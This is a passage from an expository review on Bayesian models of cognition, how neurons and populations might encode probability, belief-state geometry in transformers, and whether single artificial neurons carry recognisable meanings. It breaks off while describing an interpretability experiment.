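A theory that specifies little about mechanism can also be tested against fewer facts. Jones and Love complained in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that Bayesian modellers made too little use of data about mental processes and generally did not measure the environments they assumed. Bowers and Davis went further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), arguing that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities (how much each outcome matters to the person) until almost any behaviour looks close to optimal.

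One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained it with a prior that favours slow speeds. In a simple version, the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the noise in the measurement also follows a bell curve, and the best estimate is

estimated speed = measured speed × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the prior and N is the variance of the noise. If V is 9 and the measured speed is 10, the estimate is 9 when N is 1, but only 5 when poor contrast raises N to 9.

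Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster, not slower, at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that a prior that increases at high speeds could fit such results too, but according to Bowers and Davis, the only reason they gave for adopting one was that it would fit.

Modellers have the same freedom in choosing utilities. Football goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. According to one analysis, jumping early is optimal because a goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still. If goalkeepers had waited, a modeller could have called that optimal too, by assuming they cared only about saves.

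In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that experiments can refute a particular model but not a whole framework. The same is true of connectionism, whose users can choose a network's architecture, learning rule and training data. Network models of reading, for example, often use the logarithm of each word's frequency simply because it fits the data. Modellers can also measure priors independently. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum studied people's predictions of everyday quantities in 2006, they took the priors from data on how those quantities are distributed.

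This is a good answer where modellers have measured the prior, but not for speed, where they chose the prior to fit the behaviour they were explaining. The two sides also disagree about what a good fit shows. Griffiths and colleagues say that they rarely aim to prove that people are optimal, and that they use optimal solutions to explain why people behave as they do. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that in practice researchers also treat a successful model as evidence of optimality.

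None of this favours single neurons or populations. Bowers and McClelland disagree about neural codes, but both complain that Bayesian modellers neglect mechanism. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) insist that the field does care about algorithms and, ultimately, neural circuits. Griffiths and colleagues compare their models to aerodynamics, which helps to explain how birds fly without describing their muscles and bones. Bowers and Davis do raise one neural question, whether populations of neurons really perform Bayesian calculations, but the answer has to come from recordings.

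### Predicting a language model's errors from text

Language models are a better test of this kind of explanation, because researchers know what problem they trained the models to solve. Most of this training consists of predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. These effects should appear even in tasks with a fixed rule, where probability ought to make no difference.

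They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found strong support for the predictions. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Task variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding text in a cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

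The ciphers shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

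*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) returns to these results, places them at Marr's computational level, and describes the underlying argument as Bayesian. The frequency of a sentence plays the role that the prior plays in the number game. Suppose a model's imperfect reading of a cipher favours the correct answer by 100 to 1 over another sentence that is 1,000 times more common. The more common sentence is then favoured by 10 to 1 overall. If the model could read every letter with certainty, the frequency of the sentence would not matter.

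McCoy and colleagues predicted which conditions would produce more errors, but not how many more. They deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make some mistakes, so a newer model that rarely fails at them would show little or no difference between conditions. They also left out instruction tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training meant to align a model's behaviour with people's preferences.

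*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a similar argument to explain false statements. Producing only valid statements is harder than judging whether a given statement is valid. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating error-free training text. But a model that fits the distribution of text well should make certain kinds of mistake, such as getting a particular person's birthday wrong. On this account, these errors come from fitting the distribution, although a model's architecture can cause others.

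Neither argument involves neurons, and both should apply to any system that learns to predict text, whether it uses a local or a distributed code. The predictions are therefore general, but their success is not evidence for either code.

### The recipe and the trained network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) recommended this kind of explanation to neuroscientists. It takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and other programmers can understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights that anyone can inspect, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They concluded that a network's objective, architecture and learning rule explain it better than its connections or the tuning of its units, and conjectured that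 the same is true of brains.

Their argument is about how short a description of a skill or a network can be. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found such a short description of how to play Go well. Researchers had also struggled to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording attribute these difficulties to the complexity of the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short principle generates facts like these. By contrast, the human genome contains at most about six billion bits, many of them redundant, so the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be much simpler than what it ends up knowing.

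This objection applies to population-level explanations as well as single-neuron ones. Some neuroscientists hope to summarise brain activity in a few variables, as physicists summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and still be shaped by the animal's whole life.

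The argument is weaker against explanations of one behaviour at a time. A full account of a network might, like a dictionary, be enormous and impossible to compress into a few rules, yet still consist of parts a reader can understand. For example, Arora and colleagues found circuits of a few hundred neurons for choosing between "are" and "is". The recipe is also short partly because it leaves out the training data, which no person could take in either. Lillicrap and Kording were judging the methods available in 2019, and they accept that someone may yet find a useful way to describe trained networks.

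### What the training problem leaves open

An engineer who knows how a network was made can make another, but may not know how the first one works. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered correctly when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. The rarity of the second formula explains why an error was more likely, but not why the answer was 457.6, or which connections an engineer would have to change to correct it. Griffiths and colleagues concede that for people, too, a correct mechanistic account should fit behaviour better than a correct functional one, because limits in the mechanism cause departures from the ideal solution.

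The gap matters most when inputs are unlike the training data. Suppose engineers train a network to accept 2, 8, 16 and 64 and reject a few odd numbers. A network that has learned "powers of two" and one that has learned "even numbers" both get a perfect training score, but they disagree about 10. The architecture and the learning rule make some solutions more likely than others, as a prior does, but an engineer who knows both may still not know which solution the network has learned. McCoy and colleagues' approach predicts lower accuracy on rare tasks and improbable answers, which gives some guidance about unusual inputs, but it does not identify the procedure the network will follow.

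Trying the number 10 would distinguish these two rules. But a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, and two procedures may differ only on inputs nobody has thought to try. Engineers who could identify the procedure inside the network could also predict its answers to those inputs, but they would first have to know which neurons or directions to examine.

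## How could neurons carry probabilities, singly or together?

Barlow's neuron doctrine proposed a simple code for probability, in which a neuron fires faster the more likely it is that its trigger feature is present. Bayesian models of behaviour are compatible with any neural code, so testing this one requires recordings from an animal that is weighing evidence of known strength. Yang and Shadlen (2007), in *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, made such recordings in two monkeys.

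### One neuron and the weight of evidence

A monkey saw four shapes, added to a screen at half-second intervals, and then looked at a red or a green target in the hope of a reward. There were ten possible shapes, each with a fixed weight. Eight had weights of ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 or ±0.9, and the other two settled the matter for one colour unless they appeared together. The weights determined the odds:

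log₁₀(probability that red pays / probability that green pays) = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄

With weights of 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.7, the sum is 0.4. The odds in favour of red are therefore 10^0.4, or 2.5 to 1, and choosing red brings a reward on 72 per cent of trials. The shapes could form 715 combinations, too many for the monkeys to memorise.

The sum is a log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the shapes are if red will be rewarded than if green will. Gold and Shadlen (2001) had argued that this quantity is a natural one to use for decisions, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication needed to combine evidence into addition, which neurons can do. In the number game, for example, each power of two favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 0.92 bans, the units of a base-10 logarithm, and four of them favour it by 3.7 bans, or about 4,800 to 1.

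Yang and Shadlen recorded 64 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron becomes active before the eyes move to a particular part of the scene, and the experimenters put one of the targets there. After the second, third and fourth shapes, the average firing rate was about 2.5 spikes per second higher for each ban in favour of that target, compared with 1.4 after the first shape. A shape's effect also depended on when it appeared. A shape with a weight of 0.9 is worth only 0.32 bans if it comes first, because later shapes may outweigh it, and the full 0.9 if it comes last.

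The same shape could count for or against a neuron's target depending on the target's colour, so the neurons weren't simply responding to the shapes. They also signalled more than the coming eye movement. When Yang and Shadlen subtracted the activity that went with the monkey's eventual choice, 84 per cent of the neurons that had followed the evidence after the first shape still did so. After the fourth shape, only 28 per cent did, as the decision came to dominate their activity.

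An LIP neuron's signal in this task can therefore be described in one sentence, but it is weak compared with the noise. At 25 spikes per second, a neuron fires about 7.5 spikes in the 300 milliseconds over which Yang and Shadlen measured it. Typical cortical noise changes that count by two or three spikes, while a ban of evidence changes it by less than one. Other neurons must also have contributed to the monkeys' choices, because an extra spike per second from one neuron had only about the same effect on a choice as 0.1 bans of evidence. If the monkey had based its decision on a single average neuron, the effect should have been about 0.4 bans.

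Kiani and Shadlen (2009) proposed that LIP firing also represents how certain an animal is. Their monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could sometimes take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead of answering. The monkeys took it more often when the neurons fired at an intermediate rate.

Yang and Shadlen acknowledged that other quantities would fit their recordings almost as well, such as a cruder estimate that gives each shape the same value wherever it appears. The neurons also reflected each monkey's own errors about the weights. How the brain turns a shape into a number remained unknown, and LIP might only receive the result.

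### Adding spikes to multiply probabilities

A choice between two targets is a special case, because a single number describes the whole posterior. If the odds are 2.5 to 1, the probabilities are about 71 and 29 per cent. An animal judging where something is must consider many possible locations, and one firing rate cannot give a probability for each.

In 2006 Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed that the joint activity of many neurons does this, in a probabilistic population code. The idea rests on a result that Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, had reviewed. Let fᵢ(s) be the average number of spikes that neuron i fires when the stimulus is s, and nᵢ the number it fires this time. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the neurons' noise is independent, the likelihood of s is

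L(s) = Π e^(−fᵢ(s)) × fᵢ(s)^nᵢ / nᵢ!

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the neurons. Taking logarithms gives

log L(s) = Σ nᵢ log fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s) + constant

When the neurons' preferred stimuli cover the range evenly, the second sum is nearly the same for every s, so it can be ignored. Each spike then adds a fixed curve, log fᵢ(s), which depends only on which neuron fired. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006) built a model of motion perception on this principle, in which each neuron's own tuning and firing statistics determine its contribution.

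Now suppose that a second population with the same tuning responds to an independent cue, and its neurons fire mᵢ spikes. A third population could add the two, neuron by neuron:

Σ (nᵢ + mᵢ) log fᵢ(s) = Σ nᵢ log fᵢ(s) + Σ mᵢ log fᵢ(s)

The right-hand side is the sum of the two log likelihoods. Adding the spikes therefore multiplies the likelihoods, which is how Bayes' rule combines independent evidence.

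For example, an animal might see something 10 degrees to its right and hear it at 14 degrees. If each neuron's tuning is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, then the likelihood of the possible angles, given the spikes, is also a bell curve. Its centre is the average of the neurons' preferred angles, with each neuron counted once per spike, and its standard deviation is 20 degrees divided by the square root of the total number of spikes.

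| Cue | Spikes | Centre | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 100 | 10° | 2° |
| Hearing | 25 | 14° | 4° |
| Both, added | 125 | 10.8° | 1.8° |

The usual formula for combining cues gives the same answer. It weights each cue by one over its variance, here 1/4 and 1/16, so sight counts four times as much as hearing and the combined estimate is (4 × 10 + 14) / 5 = 10.8. The population doing the adding needs no separate signal that sight is more reliable, because the more reliable cue has already produced more spikes.

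One neuron's spike count is ambiguous in this code. Twenty spikes might mean that the object is close to the neuron's preferred angle, or that it is further away but the evidence is strong. Two neurons together can be less ambiguous. Suppose that one averages 40 spikes for upward motion and 20 for downward, and the other does the reverse. Each spike from the first then doubles the odds of upward motion, and each spike from the second halves them. If they fire 33 and 27 spikes, the odds are 2⁶, or 64 to 1. A downstream neuron that subtracted the second count from the first would track a log likelihood ratio, which is what an LIP neuron seems to signal. A population code at one stage can therefore produce a neuron at the next whose firing can be interpreted on its own.

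Pouget and colleagues note that brains almost never need to convert such a code into a single value, since later stages can compute with it directly. But the simple sum depends on the type of noise, and shared noise, which is common in cortex, complicates it. Anything that made all the neurons fire faster without new evidence would also make the animal overconfident. The bell-shaped tuning in the example can only produce a likelihood with one peak. If half the spikes come from neurons that prefer 10 degrees and half from neurons that prefer 170, the likelihood peaks at 90. Tuning curves of other shapes can avoid this.

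### Activity as a series of guesses

In a probabilistic population code, the pattern of activity at one moment describes the whole distribution, whereas in a sampling code each pattern represents one sample from the posterior, and the distribution appears only over time. If the posterior has a mean of 10.8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.8, the activity might represent 11.9 degrees, then 9.7, then 10.4, with about two thirds of the samples between 9.0 and 12.6. A sampling code can represent a posterior with peaks at 10 and 170 degrees just as easily, because some samples fall near each peak.

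*Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* develops this theory for the first stages of vision. The theory treats much of the variability in cortical responses as a signal of uncertainty, whereas other theories ignore variability or model it as unstructured noise.

Single neurons can have clear meanings in a sampling code. In a simple version, each neuron stands for one variable, such as the strength of an edge at a particular place and angle, and its activity over time gives the probability of each strength. Relations between variables can be seen only by recording neurons together. For example, a shaded disc may be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. If one neuron stands for "bump" and another for "lit from above", each will be active half the time. A researcher recording either neuron alone would conclude that the odds were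 even, but would miss that the two are always active together.

The main drawback is the time this takes. If a circuit produced a new, independent guess every 20 milliseconds, it would have ten after 200 milliseconds. Their average would be a good estimate, but a possibility with a 5 per cent probability would have a 60 per cent chance of not appearing among them.

Some evidence for sampling comes from spontaneous activity, which occurs without a stimulus. The posterior is then just the prior, so spontaneous activity should consist of samples from the prior. Averaging the posterior over everything an animal normally sees also gives the prior, if the animal's internal model is accurate. Spontaneous activity should therefore come to resemble the average response to natural scenes as the animal learns. Berkes and colleagues reported in 2011 that this happens in the visual cortex of growing ferrets.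 This evidence is indirect because maturing connections could make the two kinds of activity more alike without any sampling.

The theory also predicts that a stronger stimulus should reduce uncertainty, and therefore variability, but the variance of a neuron's spike count usually rises with its firing rate. Supporters therefore have to look for the predicted drop in variability relative to the firing rate, or in the variability of the voltage inside the cell.

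### What recordings can decide

Walker and colleagues (2020) tested whether uncertainty in the visual cortex affects behaviour. Monkeys saw a striped pattern and judged whether its angle came from a narrow or a wide range, both with the same centre. The best answer depends on both the angle and how precisely the monkey has seen it. For each trial, the researchers used an artificial network to decode a full likelihood function from a population of neurons in the primary visual cortex. The width of this function helped predict the monkey's choice, even among trials with the same contrast. Chance variation in the activity seems to have changed how uncertain the monkeys were, and they seem to have taken this into account.

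This is better evidence than a successful decoder alone, but it doesn't identify the code, because the artificial network could use any feature of the spike counts that was informative about the angle. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) argues that being able to decode a distribution from neurons never proves that the brain represents one. It proposes two criteria that don't depend on a particular code. Source invariance requires the representation of uncertainty to stay the same whatever causes the uncertainty, and probabilistic transfer requires the brain to be able to use that representation in new tasks.

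The two population theories may be compatible. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* recounts a 2018 analysis showing that a network that samples the strengths of the features in an image can also be a probabilistic population code for the angle of a striped pattern. The same spikes then represent the image features through samples and the angle through a population code.

Recent work has extended the dispute beyond vision to the head-direction neurons of flies and mice, whose activity forms a bump on a ring that acts as an internal compass. One earlier theory held that the bump grows or shrinks as evidence about direction agrees or conflicts. But according to *Combining Sampling Methods with Attractor Dynamics in Spiking Models of Head-Direction Systems*, a 2025 preprint, the bump in invertebrates does not seem to change size in darkness, when the animal should be less certain.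 The published version of the model (Pjanovic, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026, *Combining sampling and attractor dynamics in spiking models of head direction systems*) instead represents uncertainty through fluctuations of a stable bump. The model is a simulation, and the preprint says important questions remain about how local interactions between neurons could produce sampling outside sensory areas.

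Brain imaging in people has complicated Barlow's version of the theory, in which activity rises steadily with probability. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* (2025) looked for areas whose activity depends on how probable an event is. An analysis that allowed only straight-line relations detected none, but a more flexible one detected them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. If neurons there have preferred probabilities, one that responds most to 30 per cent might fire equally at 20 and 40, and only a comparison with other neurons could distinguish the two. But imaging averages over many neurons, so the study cannot show how any one of them is tuned.

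### The posterior inside a transformer

The same question is easier to study in artificial networks, where researchers can choose the process that generates the data, calculate the correct posterior and record every activity value. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. To predict the next token as well as possible, a network has to infer which state the process is in.

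Suppose there are three states. At each step the process stays where it is with a probability of 90 per cent, or moves to each of the others with a probability of 5 per cent. It then emits a letter. State 1 emits A 85 per cent of the time and each other letter 7.5 per cent, and states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees an A should believe in the three states to the degree of 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent. Before the next letter, the process may have moved, so these become 77, 11 and 11. If the letter is B, the observer multiplies them by 7.5, 85 and 7.5 per cent, the chances of a B in each state, and rescales the results to add up to 100. The new belief is 36, 59 and 5 per cent. In matrix form, the rule is

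η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the old belief, T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other while emitting token x, and multiplying by **1** adds up the entries.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For this kind of process, the points for different texts form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 entries of the transformer's final running state to the correct beliefs, and the map produced almost the same fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point at the centre.

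In a second process, two random digits determine the third, and many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. No single layer's complete activation vector contained the whole posterior, and the researchers recovered it only by combining the activity of all the layers.

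A linear map shows that the information is present, but not how the network computes it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the computation for one-layer transformers in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Exact updating has to go through the tokens in order, but attention handles them all at once, so it adds a separate correction for each token, with smaller corrections from earlier tokens. For the text "AB" in the example above, their equation gives 51, 63 and −14 per cent. The last figure can't be a probability, so attention's output is only a rough approximation of the belief. The MLP block that follows turns it into a close match to the correct posterior.

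The match may never become perfect. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on the three-state process with the settings used above. Over 10 million training steps, their predictions and the belief readout improved together. In one network trained ten times longer, the readout then became slightly worse and levelled off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of limited size, which cannot express the exact posterior, settles on an approximation.

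Other network designs can represent beliefs too, but not all do so reliably. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that Mamba, a design without attention, arranged its activity around five corners for a process with five hidden states. In an LSTM, an older design, activity barely predicted how uncertain the posterior was. However, Shai and colleagues cite a later study, building on their own discovery, that found belief geometry in recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs.

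### From invented processes to ordinary text

Real text depends on many hidden variables, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), five independent processes with three-dimensional hidden states jointly determined each token. A posterior over every combination would need 3⁵ − 1, or 242, dimensions. Because the processes were independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so five two-dimensional posteriors contain the same information. The transformers used about ten dimensions and represented each process in its own plane, perpendicular to the others. When the processes were made slightly dependent, the transformers still learned the separate posteriors first, although this made their predictions worse. They added more dimensions later.

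Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to natural language by using Google's Gemma-2-2B to write 400,000 short documents. At each token, Jerpelea pushed the model's activity along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A new transformer then learned to predict the documents without any information about the directions. A linear readout of its activity accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the correct posterior and identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

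Most of this readout's performance did not depend on training on the ring, since a transformer trained on documents in which the direction jumped at random among the eight reached 41 per cent on the same test. The average activity for each direction distinguished the two networks more clearly. In the transformer trained on the ring, a circle in the correct order fitted these averages better than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the comparison network, the correct order did not fit unusually well.

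No one planted a variable in the training text of ordinary language models, so researchers have to guess what to look for. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of sparse-autoencoder features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape. Such a shape can arise without any mixture of beliefs if each feature covers a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature. It did for 5 of 13 groups, and for none of three groups assembled at random. The most promising group seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, and pushing activity towards its corners changed the text accordingly. However, it passed the prediction test only near the corners, although a belief should matter most between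 them.

### Does any one of these neurons mean something?

The geometry of the activations alone cannot show whether neurons carry probabilities singly or together. A network could have 15 neurons, one for each state of five three-state processes, with each activation equal to the probability of its state. Every neuron would then have an exact meaning. The three probabilities for each process must add up to 1, so they vary in only two dimensions, and the activations as a whole vary in ten, as in the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied. Rotating the axes would leave the same ten dimensions but make every neuron impossible to interpret on its own. A linear map would recover the posterior equally well in both cases.

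The experiments also measured the running state, whose separate entries have no special status in the network's operations. The hidden neurons of the MLP block, which turns the sketch into a belief in Piotrowski and colleagues' account, are a more promising place to look. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examined such neurons in a related task, in which a transformer wrote out the successive states of a system that followed fixed rules. In layer 11, about 15.5 per cent of the hidden neurons were each active for exactly those inputs that led to one particular state. Each state had several such neurons, which together promoted the token that named it.

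These neurons can be read one at a time, and many of them mark the same few states. But the rules fully determined the next state, so the neurons only had to mark it. To carry a posterior in the way Barlow imagined, a neuron would have to be about half as active when its state had a probability of 50 per cent as when that state was certain, and this task never involved such uncertainty.

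## Do single artificial neurons correspond to recognisable things better than other directions do?

The neurons that marked states in that transformer had exact meanings, but the task was artificial and had only a few states. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a neuron with a clear meaning in a network trained on ordinary writing. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable during this training, but the value of one unit came to separate the two kinds.

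### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues tested this unit on film reviews. A threshold on its value classified 92.30 per cent of them correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that the unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. Fixing the unit's value also changed what the network wrote. At one extreme, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the other it produced complaints, though some of these included praise.

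The conclusion about information doesn't follow from the two percentages, because the other 4,095 units might hold the same information again. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by training classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron on four collections of reviews:

| Units the classifier could use | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
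|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Other units therefore also held a good deal of information about sentiment. But they removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and left the LSTM intact, so the network's own predictions may still have depended on it.

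Even the label "sentiment" may be an overstatement. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank review cut accuracy from 92 to 52 per cent for the classifier that used all the units. The network's final activity seems to reflect the sentiment of the last few words at least as much as that of the whole review. However, adding a single word made little difference to much longer reviews.

Later researchers did not limit their search for sentiment to single neurons. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that one direction mostly captured sentiment in a range of models, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other.

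### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and text

The artificial neurons most like human concept cells come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neuron 244 in the layer before the output, which responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". It also responds to real spiders. A neuron for human faces in an older image network hardly responded to drawings of faces.

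Goh and colleagues found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. The human "Aniston" neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, so the two neurons may respond to similar things despite their different names.

OpenAI reported that most neurons in the version of CLIP it examined were easy to interpret. One responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and adding those characters to a picture of a dog could make the model classify it as a piggy bank. However, the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, even though CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco. They also could not explain this ability with neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspected that a direction, or some more complicated pattern, carried the information.

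Striking examples don't show how common such neurons are. A more systematic search is Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, which examined TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital emergency records and measured how much each of its neurons revealed about each kind of diagnosis. A neuron's score for a diagnosis is

−log(share of neurons that are at least as informative about it)

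and its selectivity is its score for one diagnosis divided by the sum of its scores for all of them. The most informative of 2,304 neurons scores 7.7, and a middling neuron scores 0.7. A neuron that was the most informative about one diagnosis and middling for ten others would have a selectivity of about 0.53. Most neurons were not selective for anything, and the highest selectivity was 0.73, so Knauer and Rodner found no grandmother cells.

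Even if many neurons in a network had clear meanings, neurons might not be special, because any direction might look just as meaningful. In that case, choosing to study neurons would be a matter of convenience.

### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this with networks that recognised handwritten digits and photographs. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most. They then chose random directions in the same layer and collected the images that lay furthest along each one.

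The images that most activated one neuron might share a rounded lower stroke or a diagonal one. But the images for a random direction had just as much in common, such as a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting what the layer represented, and that the meaning seemed to be in the layer's activation space as a whole. However, they judged the images by eye and did not score either kind of direction.

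In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a measurable version of the test. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each neuron responds to the same pattern everywhere in a picture, giving a map of where it is active. The method compares this map with areas that people have labelled, for example as "lamp". The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron is active over 60 squares of a grid and the lamp covers 50, with an overlap of 30, they cover 80 squares in total and the score is 30/80, or 0.375.

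*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the method, sets out two possible explanations for why some neurons match labels well. Either most directions may match something, and neurons do so only because they are directions too, or training may align concepts with individual neurons. To test this, the researchers applied random rotations to the activation vectors in a layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. A rotation is reversible, so it loses no information, but each new axis mixes many neurons. If most directions were equally meaningful, the new axes would have matched the labels as well as the original ones did.

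Rotated axes matched recognisable concepts significantly less well than single neurons did in both networks tested. For most of the concepts the researchers illustrated, the best single neuron also matched better than the best rotated axis.

Szegedy and colleagues' result does not really contradict this. A network that recognises digits gives similar activation vectors to similar digits, so the few images furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Network Dissection is a stricter test because it lowers a neuron's score when the neuron is active where the labelled object is absent or inactive where it is present.

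### Why a network's own axes might matter

Rotation changes what some parts of a network compute but not others. For example, suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 2 and −1. After ReLU, their activations are 2 and 0.

Now rotate the axes before applying ReLU, using

new first value = 0.8 × first − 0.6 × second

new second value = 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second

Rotating the sums (2, −1) gives (2.2, 0.4). Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1). Without the rotation, ReLU would give (2, 0). ReLU acts on each axis separately, so the result depends on which axes it acts on. This makes the neurons a privileged basis. The gated neurons of current language models also form a privileged basis, because Swish acts on each gate reading separately and the model then multiplies the result by the same neuron's input reading.

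A weighted sum, by contrast, doesn't depend on the axes. If the next step adds the two original values with weights of 1 and 1, it gets 2 − 1 = 1. Rotating the values gives (2.2, 0.4), and rotating the weights the same way gives (0.2, 1.4). The weighted sum is still 0.2 × 2.2 + 1.4 × 0.4 = 1.

In a transformer, every attention or MLP block begins by taking weighted sums of the running state and ends by adding a vector to it. An engineer could therefore rotate the running state, along with all the weights that read from it or write to it, without changing the model's answers. (The rescaling before each block depends on the length of the state, which rotation preserves, and any fixed scaling of separate entries can move into the weights that follow.) The model's operations therefore give no reason to expect any single entry of the running state to mean something by itself. Training might still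 favour some entries, because common training methods adjust each weight at its own rate.

Szegedy and colleagues made a similar point about word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Rotating all the vectors together preserves their relations, so the individual numbers in a vector are unlikely to mean anything.

A privileged basis favours the alignment of concepts with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it. An investigator might also find other directions that are easier to understand than the neurons. Comparing neurons with random rotations can't rule this out, because neurons could be easier to understand than random directions but harder than carefully chosen ones.

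### What people can recognise

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with directions fitted to a network's activity. Of the 481 people recruited for its three online experiments, 392 completed them successfully.

In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or lay far along a fitted direction, and nine that did not. Two more pictures appeared in the middle, and the participant had to choose the one that belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time. Each participant did 40 trials, all with neurons or all with fitted directions. The experiments covered 80 neurons in each of two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and one fitted direction for each neuron.

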